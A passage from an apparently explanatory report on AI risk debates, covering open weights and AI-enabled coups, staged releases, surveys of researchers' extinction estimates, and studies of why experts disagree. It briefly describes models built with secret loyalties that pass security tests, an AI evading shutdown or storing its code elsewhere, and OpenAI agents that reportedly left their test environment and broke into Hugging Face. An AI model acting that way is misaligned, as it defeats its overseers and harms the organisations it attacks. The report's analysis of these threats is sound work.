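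Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that China does not dominate their use worldwide. Businesses that would otherwise have downloaded a less safe model would benefit. But an attacker can still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

### AI that obeys the wrong people

In a more violent version of LeCun's worry about a few companies, a few people use AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy. As in gradual disempowerment, rulers would no longer need people's cooperation, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an order. The AI in this scenario does what its owners want, so better alignment could make a coup easier.

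Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, such as military robots that pass security tests but answer to someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that far exceeds human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

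Open weights help most when the danger is that one group has exclusive access to a powerful model. A government would find it harder to outwit journalists, courts and opposition parties if they could run a model nearly as good as its own. But people with the same weights can have very different amounts of computing power. A government might be able to run a million copies of a model while its opponents could run only a thousand. Plotters would also keep their newest model private, and if AI was speeding up AI research, a six-month lead might be enough for them to succeed.

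Openness is a weaker safeguard against secret loyalties. Outsiders can search published weights for signs of a secret loyalty, though Davidson and colleagues expect these to be hard to detect. An army is unlikely to publish its robots' weights, so somebody with legal authority has to audit them internally. An open model could also carry a secret loyalty, which everyone who downloaded it would bring into their systems.

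Publishing weights does not stop a general from replacing soldiers with loyal machines, and it might help. The general could modify an open model to obey nobody else, and no company could notice or refuse. Two better protections are laws on how governments may use AI and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend both, along with more oversight of frontier laboratories. They also want those laboratories to share their systems with multiple stakeholders, which is much more limited than releasing them to everyone.

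Someone who fears a coup has good reason to support open models, but even better reason to want inspectors inside the laboratories that keep their models closed. The newest systems would be the most useful for seizing power, and the public would have nothing as good for at least their first few months.

### Between open and closed

In a staged release, developers widen access in steps and watch for harm before each one. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It first published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. Cornell researchers later tested how credible the model's writing was, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A half-sized version that OpenAI had published in August scored 6.72 out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91.

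LeCun treats GPT-2 as the first of many false alarms. The scores suggest that withholding the full model prevented little harm. But a staged release is supposed to end in publication if the feared harm doesn't appear, and OpenAI published the full model that November, after a nine-month delay. Publishing the full model can't be undone, though, so a staged release protects only against harms that appear at an earlier stage.

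Developers can also give selected people access to a closed model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that after the July attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. This could keep filters from blocking legitimate security work, but the defenders would have to send their logs to an outside company, in this case the one whose agents had attacked them. Similar programmes let researchers inspect models without a public release. They do least for people who worry about monopoly or dependence, because the company chooses whom to admit and can revoke access.

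Governments may want to make that choice themselves. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative. By July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. A short list of approved users may keep a model from criminals, but it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. That access would be less dangerous if the criteria were public and the list included institutions that can oppose the government.

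Tests before release would be especially useful for open models, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. Yet in August the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary vetting scheme (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In December a software trade group urged Congress to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). An exemption makes sense for models too weak to cause much damage, but it is hard to justify for the strongest ones.

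American tests would miss most of the best open models unless Chinese developers took part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech. Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

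## What surveys of AI researchers show

At least half of the AI researchers who answered a survey in October 2023 put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. In another survey, in the summer of 2024, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry about AI. Campaigners for a pause can cite the first survey, while people who put present harms first can cite the second. The results are compatible, since a researcher could see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something else. Neither result is enough to tell whether researchers form two camps.

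### A 5% risk and a 3% worry

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research group in California that focuses on existential risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. It offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Respondents gave their probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but AI Impacts randomly varied the cause and time limit they were asked about.

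| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. The question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so a headline about a 5% chance of extinction overstates what respondents said.

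*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a University College London (UCL) survey, found that existential risk came up in 3.4% of written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers with recent AI preprints, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories for each answer.

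Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%. Three worry most about extinction, and the other 97 worry more about fraud, propaganda or unemployment, which they think AI is almost certain to make worse. AI Impacts would report a median of 5% for this group, and UCL would report that 3% worry most about extinction. The table compares this group with two other invented groups.

| Invented group of 100 | Median risk | Most worried about extinction |
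|---|---|---|
| All say 5%, and 97 worry more about something else | 5% | 3% |
| All say 5%, and all worry most about extinction | 5% | 100% |
| 97 say 0%, and the three who worry most about extinction say 90% | 0% | 3% |

Answers to UCL's question could look the same whether nearly everyone in the field sees a modest risk or a few people see a very high risk and the rest see none. Answers to AI Impacts' question show which is the case, but not how much the risk matters to respondents compared with everything else AI might do.

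Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, which O'Donovan and colleagues call a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. But no single worry dominated. The most common, malicious use, came up in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias came up in 4.5%. Anyone who takes the figure for existential risk as a reason to pay it less attention has nearly as good a reason to pay less attention to bias, and few people who put present harms first would accept that.

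The categories also split worries that an AI safety researcher would probably group together. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified safety fears for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. With existential risk, these add up to 12%. Since some answers fell into several categories, the share that mentioned at least one of the five is between 4% and 12%.

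The two teams' results were closer when their questions were more alike. AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. UCL's respondents chose from a list of possible harms, and disinformation was among their top three, along with cybercrime and the use of data without consent.

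### Who answers

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has criticised UCL's survey methods. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she puts UCL's response rate at 4%, rather than the 7.6% UCL reports, and her own survey's at 15%. Grace and UCL disagree about what to count as a response.

| Counted as a response | Number | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
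| Kept for analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

UCL's figure matches the number of people who started its survey, while Grace's matches the number whose answers UCL used. UCL dropped a fifth of the completed surveys, presumably because it kept only respondents who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. It would be fairer to compare completed surveys for both. About 95% of AI Impacts' respondents finished, so its rate would be about 14%, against 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts excluded bounced emails from its total and UCL gives no figure for them, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. Grace is still right that a much larger share of the people she invited took part.

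A higher response rate reduces the room for bias but doesn't remove it. In a separate question that nearly everyone answered, 57.8% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If 17.4% of the invited researchers who hold this view answered the survey, but only 12.7% of the others did, then half of all invited researchers hold it. Any larger gap in response rates would put the median among all invited researchers below 5%. Gaps of this size do occur, since women took part at only about two thirds of the overall rate.

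Grace points out that her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey included questions about extinction. Nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction. Some other bias could remain, but AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced the 5% on their own.

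Samples that do attract worried people give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer to an adapted version of AI Impacts' question was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and people picked a range instead of typing a number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed since the AI Impacts survey. All of these probably contributed to the gap, but the figures don't show how much each did.

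At the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25%, five times the usual figure for researchers and about half the Harvard audience's. They also strongly supported more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, such as in a coup, so those who fear AI most are not all thinking of AI escaping its makers' control.

Surveys use the word "expert" for quite different groups. Pew Research Center counted authors and presenters at 21 conferences as experts, including some conferences on business, policy or ethics, but surveyed only people living in the United States. UCL's respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. People at AI companies were underrepresented in UCL's sample relative to their influence on the technology.

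### What the wording does

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected that AI Impacts asks many of its questions from the perspective of people who worry about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for forecasts at all. They argue that this treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future and reveals little about how uncertain or divided researchers are.

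Grace answers that many people used to assume nobody working in AI worried about extinction. If so, even rough guesses are informative, because they show that the assumption was false. She adds that every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that a guess by thousands of informed people is often better than an unstated one. She points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

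Dietterich's objection has some merit, because a detailed question about a disaster can make that disaster seem more likely. The claim that AI Impacts' method hides disagreement is less convincing, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers, which ranged from zero to very high probabilities.

The results show how wording can affect answers. The median probability of extinction was 10% when AI Impacts asked about losing control of AI and 5% when it asked about AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts had found the same two medians in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

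Grace and colleagues also discuss a study by Karger and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. College graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who simply gave a percentage.

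If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% would mean very little, but Grace doubts that they did. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reply to the charge that people merely rounded up, but it doesn't rule out that they had no settled estimate before AI Impacts asked for one. In that case, 5% may mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it".

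Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, say they don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years.

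Some of the forecasts have also proved wrong. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. OpenAI's models did it in three, with their proof of the local smoothing conjecture. This is a reason to treat respondents as knowledgeable about AI rather than as skilled forecasters, though it doesn't make them wrong about extinction, which is a different sort of question.

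Opinions can change quickly too. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from AI Impacts' previous survey, conducted only about a year before, though the estimates for extinction hardly changed. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as coming "soon", and little is known about what researchers think after the events of 2026.

### Hopeful and worried at once

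AI Impacts tested fairly directly whether researchers split into two camps, one that expects good things from AI and mostly dismisses catastrophe, and another that fears catastrophe and mostly expects bad things. It asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and then to assign probabilities totaling 100% to possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

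Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48.4% of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The net optimists who did so make up about 33% of the whole sample (68.3% × 48.4%). Since 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, a majority of that group were net optimists. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely *good* outcome.

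Respondents also gave a range of probabilities, without clustering at the two extremes. About 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, 20% put it from 5% to just under 10%, 28% from 10% to just under 25%, and 10% at 25% or more. Any cutoff between "doomers" and the rest would separate many people with similar estimates. Grace and colleagues conclude that researchers' views are more complex than an "optimism vs pessimism" axis can represent.

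The researchers UCL surveyed were hopeful too. Among them, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. The 87% includes people who think the benefits and risks are equal, so not all of them are necessarily optimists. Many could also think there is a 5% risk of catastrophe, like the net optimists in the AI Impacts sample.

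### Two clusters or five profiles

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) finds two "world views" among AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He also invited safety researchers from a fellowship he attended.

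Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field checked which answers tended to occur together. People who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

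The tool and agent views are clusters of beliefs, however, and a person can hold beliefs from both. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, which belongs to the tool view, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, which belongs to the agent view. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the participants agreed with both statements. A person can sensibly think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

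The links between the beliefs were also fairly loose. Field drew a link when the correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Stronger links would still not prove that people form two groups. If 100 researchers were spread evenly between complete calm and complete terror, the calmer ones would agree more strongly that people can switch AI off, and the more frightened ones that AI will resist. The statements would fall into two clusters even though no gap divided the researchers.

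In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), communication scholar Luye Bao sorted people rather than beliefs and found five groups. Bao contacted 29,655 US-based authors of AI papers in March and April 2022, and 2,352 (8%) completed most of the questions. Bao excluded those whose work was not really about AI and analysed 2,199.

The scientists rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from "not at all likely" to "certain". Bao used eight of these ratings, covering four benefits and four risks. The benefits were a stronger economy, better national security, better health and help against terrorism. The risks were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and lost jobs.

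Bao first reduced each rating to low, middle or high, then applied latent class analysis. This method treats the sample as a mixture of a few hidden types of people, each with its own typical pattern of answers. A computer estimates the patterns and the size of each type, for two types, then three, and so on. Adding types nearly always improves the fit, so the analyst penalizes each added type and looks for the best balance between fit and simplicity. Bao chose five types, partly by this test and partly because the five made sense in theory.

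In 2025 Bao published the research with Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard in the *Journal of Risk Research*. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the team used a related method, latent profile analysis, which usually works with the original ratings instead of broad categories. The team again found five types, but some were very different in size.

| Type | Benefits | Risks | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, article | Public, article |
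|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | High | Low | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | Low | High | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

In both analyses of the survey, the largest group of scientists, at about 41%, expects AI to do a great deal of good and a great deal of harm. But the sceptics shrank by more than half between the analyses and the ambiguous group more than tripled, although both analyses used the same survey. The treatment of moderate answers probably explains part of this difference. If Bao's categories count every answer from "likely" to "certain" as high, they treat someone who finds a risk merely likely the same as someone who is sure of it. With the original ratings, the first person may end up in the middle.

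The exact number and size of the groups depend heavily on the method, but one result in the dissertation does not. How scientists rated the benefits accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how they rated the risks. If there were two camps, scientists who saw large benefits would see small risks, and the reverse.

The size of the ambivalent group fits this. In the dissertation, 64% of scientists belong to the two types that see high benefits, and 62% to the two that see high risks. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 40% of scientists (64% × 62%) would hold both, and Bao found 41%. The same calculation with the article's figures gives 31%, and the ambivalent group there is larger than that. If scientists were divided into two camps, ambivalence would be rare. Separate scales for benefits and risks describe these scientists better than a single scale, and probably better than five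 distinct groups.

Field's two clusters and Bao's five profiles are therefore answers to different questions.

| | Field | Bao |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Disputed statements, mostly about control and catastrophe | The likelihood of four benefits and four risks |
| What the analysis grouped | Beliefs | People |
| Size of the sample | 111 | 2,199 |
| Result | Two clusters | Five types |

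Field asked very little about AI's benefits, so he could hardly have found people who see both high benefits and high risks. Bao didn't ask about extinction or loss of control, so a scientist with a P(doom) of 50% could belong to any of the five types. 111 people are too few to establish five types reliably, even if they exist.

The dissertation suggests that scientists and the public see two of AI's risks as about equally likely, but that scientists think a stronger economy is more likely. The figures in the *Journal of Risk Research* article alone might give the impression that scientists are simply more relaxed than everyone else. The dissertation compares the scientists with 2,700 American adults whom researchers surveyed in early 2020 for *Whose AI?* (2022). On the seven-point scale, scientists averaged 5.2 for the chance that AI gives some people too much power, and the public averaged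 5.1. For lost jobs, the averages were 5.0 and 5.1. For a stronger economy, they were 5.2 and 3.7.

Scientists and the public saw about equally large risks, but scientists expected much larger benefits. These results do not fit the idea that experts dismiss the public's fears. The comparison is getting old, though, since both surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT, and they were conducted two years apart.

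### When to build AGI

Field also asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or developing more powerful and general systems as fast as possible.

Most safety researchers favoured building AGI "eventually, but not soon". This answer fits neither camp, since the people who give it oppose rapid development but still want AGI. Their position is close to that of people who want a pause until the technology is safe. Answers from industry varied more, with 36% apparently in favour of rapid development. Field found little consensus within or between the professional groups.

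These group results come from very few people. Field's average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The industry figures are consistent with a group of 14, in which 36% would be five people. Field's survey shows that people hold intermediate positions, but it isn't useful for estimating how common those positions are.

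AI Impacts asked a larger sample of researchers a related question: which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally?

Among respondents, 35% preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% preferred the current speed. Only 5% wanted progress to be much slower, and 16% wanted it to be much faster. Respondents answered on the assumption that all projects would change speed together, which removes the fear that a careful country or company would fall behind. Some of those who preferred slower progress might therefore oppose a pause in their own country alone. "Current speed" also meant the speed in 2023, and someone who was comfortable with that may well want to slow down now.

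Full-speed accelerationism also found little support among the scientists Bao surveyed. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. Even the positive group averaged 2.7, indicating slight disagreement, while the sceptics averaged 1.8. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

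Researchers who agree on caution still disagree about whether AGI is inevitable. In UCL's survey, which left respondents to decide what AGI meant, 51% thought it was, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it was inevitable). Researchers who rejected inevitability worried more about hype (10% compared with 2%).

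## The points on which the positions really part

Surveys record people's conclusions about AI but seldom their reasoning. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reconstructed the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that often turn to AI. They covered episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two they could not obtain. Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the arguments into conclusions and premises. This produced 1,943 conclusions, usually with about five premises each. For three quarters of the conclusions, the models had to add at least one premise that the guest had left unstated.

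### Five kinds of premise

Koçak and colleagues sorted the premises into five kinds. Some of the examples below paraphrase podcast guests. The last two columns cover the debate on existential risk.

| Kind | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
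| Factual | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | "Control" means a permanent guarantee of safety | 5.5% | 4.1% |

To find the disagreements, the models compared each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same guest. For each of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root disagreement if it did not depend on any other clash, so settling the others would not remove it.

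Facts make up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, so opponents mostly accept each other's facts. They disagree much more about what AI will do and what would follow. Within each topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, with neither side relying much more on forecasts or values than the other.

The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they contain far less information than 9,182 independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions. Causal disagreements were still between 6 and 17 percentage points more common than expected from the share of causal premises.

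### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun concluded on the podcast that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, and that people can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI will spread too quickly to give anyone a lasting advantage.

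The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that permanently controlling a superintelligence is impossible, and compared it to building a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, with no chance to try again after an existential failure. During that time, the software would be rewriting itself and perhaps storing parts of its code elsewhere.

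Koçak and colleagues' method traced the conflict to three root disagreements:

1. Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (Forecast)
2. Can a large number of well-behaved AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (Causal)
3. Does the history of countermeasures apply to failures that leave no chance of recovery? (Factual)

Four other disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed on the first question. Neither man thinks extinction is acceptable. The third question is factual only in a loose sense, since no one could answer it by consulting records.

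Yampolskiy's standard makes sense if failures are permanent, though it may seem unreasonable because nobody can guarantee that aeroplanes will never crash either. A 1% chance of failure each year adds up to a 63% chance of at least one failure over a century. People should expect about one accident in that time if they can recover from it, but if they can't, humanity probably won't survive the century. So whether a "manageable" risk is good enough depends on whether people can repair the damage.

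### When optimists and pessimists don't contradict each other

Koçak and colleagues also examined debates about jobs and about human relationships, such as whether chatbots make good companions. Many of the seemingly opposed conclusions in those debates turned out to be compatible.

| Debate | Optimist–pessimist pairs | Pairs that contradict each other | Main root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
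| Existential risk | 9,182 | 7,526 (82.0%) | Causal (40.1%), forecast (25.7%) |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 869 (36.9%) | Forecast (47.8%), causal (37.8%) |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 265 (25.7%) | Causal (42.3%), evaluative (about a third) |

In nearly two thirds of the study's pairs about jobs, and three quarters of those about relationships, one person could hold both the optimist's conclusion and the pessimist's. For instance, someone can believe that AI will create many new jobs and that displaced workers will suffer badly in the meantime.

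Even the pairs that conflict often agree on a lot. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether the labour market will correct itself, and what society owes those who lose out. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the reductions she had measured, but he values human company more, so better data on loneliness would not resolve their disagreement.

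The two-camp story fits existential risk better. At least one side must be wrong in 82.0% of the pairs, and only 16 of the 209 conclusions were neutral. But the study sorts every conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, so it could not have revealed a third camp. It also sorts conclusions rather than people, and the 40 excluded pairs show that some guests drew both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

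The sample is also a limit, because Fridman chooses his guests and his interviews favour scientific and technical arguments. Disputes about values might be more common elsewhere. The study also relies on language models at every stage. DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. However, they checked the arguments against summaries written by language models, and they did not check the later step that produced the 82.0%, in which the models judged whether conclusions conflicted.

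### An experiment in changing minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, instead brought together 22 people who disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this "adversarial collaboration". The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting geopolitical events.

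The participants spent about 25 to 100 hours each reading, debating and forecasting. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could change their estimates of the risk by 2100. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

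One of the best short-term cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

Even a good question can do little to narrow the gap between two forecasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and would move to 25% if the answer were yes or 10% if it were no. A sceptic at 0.12% would move to 1.1% or 0.1%. A yes would make both more worried but widen the gap between them from about 20 points to 24, while a no would narrow it to about 10. For these estimates to be consistent with their current ones, the concerned forecaster must think a yes is about 67% likely, and the sceptic only 2%. So they disagree both about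 the likely answer and about what it would mean for the risk.

When OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they came closer to the behaviour in METR's question than most sceptics would have expected in 2023. But agents that can break into a company may still be unable to survive its attempts to shut them down.

The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. The median estimate of the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The estimates were closer partly because the question included disasters milder than extinction, but people who give such outcomes a 30% chance are hardly optimists about AI. The two groups disagreed largely about how soon AI would far surpass humans,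 whether it would develop goals that lead to extinction, and how well society would respond to harm from weaker systems.

Koçak and colleagues see the experiment as support for their own finding that the disagreement is mainly about causes and forecasts. Months of discussion give people plenty of time to bring up unstated values. But with only 22 participants, the experiment is weak evidence of how common each view is.

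### Six positions, four cruxes

Most disagreements in the podcast study and the forecasting experiment concern how fast AI will progress, whether people can fix its failures and whether defences can keep up. Policy also depends on whether concentrated or dispersed control is more dangerous. The table gives the usual answers of six groups, though individuals within each group differ.

| Position | Speed of progress | Can people repair failures? | Can defence keep up? | More dangerous form of control |
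|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | Opinions vary, and little depends on it | Yes, if courts and regulators act | Only with enforceable rules | Concentrated |
| Normal technology | Fast in methods, slow in adoption | Mostly | Yes, if governments invest in it | Concentrated |
| Slow down now | Too fast for safety research | Not once superintelligence fails badly | Not against superintelligence | Either, while alignment is unsolved |
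| Build while warning | Very fast | Today's failures, but perhaps not later ones | Doubtful, especially in biology | Amodei and Altman emphasise different dangers |
| Defensive accelerationism | Possibly very fast | Yes, short of an AI takeover | For a time, if people build defences first | Concentrated |
| Open models | Gradual, for LeCun | Yes | Yes, if defenders have the models too | Concentrated |

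Where people fall on the scale from optimist to pessimist roughly matches their view of whether mistakes with AI can be repaired, but not their view of who should control it. Gebru, Buterin and LeCun all worry a lot about concentrated power, but they disagree about how much to fear superintelligence. On speed and repair, Buterin is closer to campaigners for a pause. He disagrees with them mainly about what defences can achieve and who should hold the technology.

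### How fast will AI progress?

Recent evidence on capability favours people who expected rapid progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as developments they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

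| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Length of task, in human working time, at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
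| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers in December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

The last row matters as much as the others. Forecasters greatly underestimated what AI could do but were right about the economy, which is what we would expect if capability and adoption move at different speeds.

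In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Benchmarks are easier than most real work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of freelance projects that AI completed to a standard a paying client would accept rose sixfold, from 2.5% to 15.8%, but AI still fell short on about five projects in six.

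Todd's results also weaken the sceptics' side of the adversarial collaboration, since superforecasters were the worst at predicting recent progress. A forecast of 0.12% that is based on slow progress now deserves less trust, although someone can underestimate AI's ability in mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

The biggest question about speed is whether AI can take over AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to generate ideas, run experiments and improve on a strong starting point.

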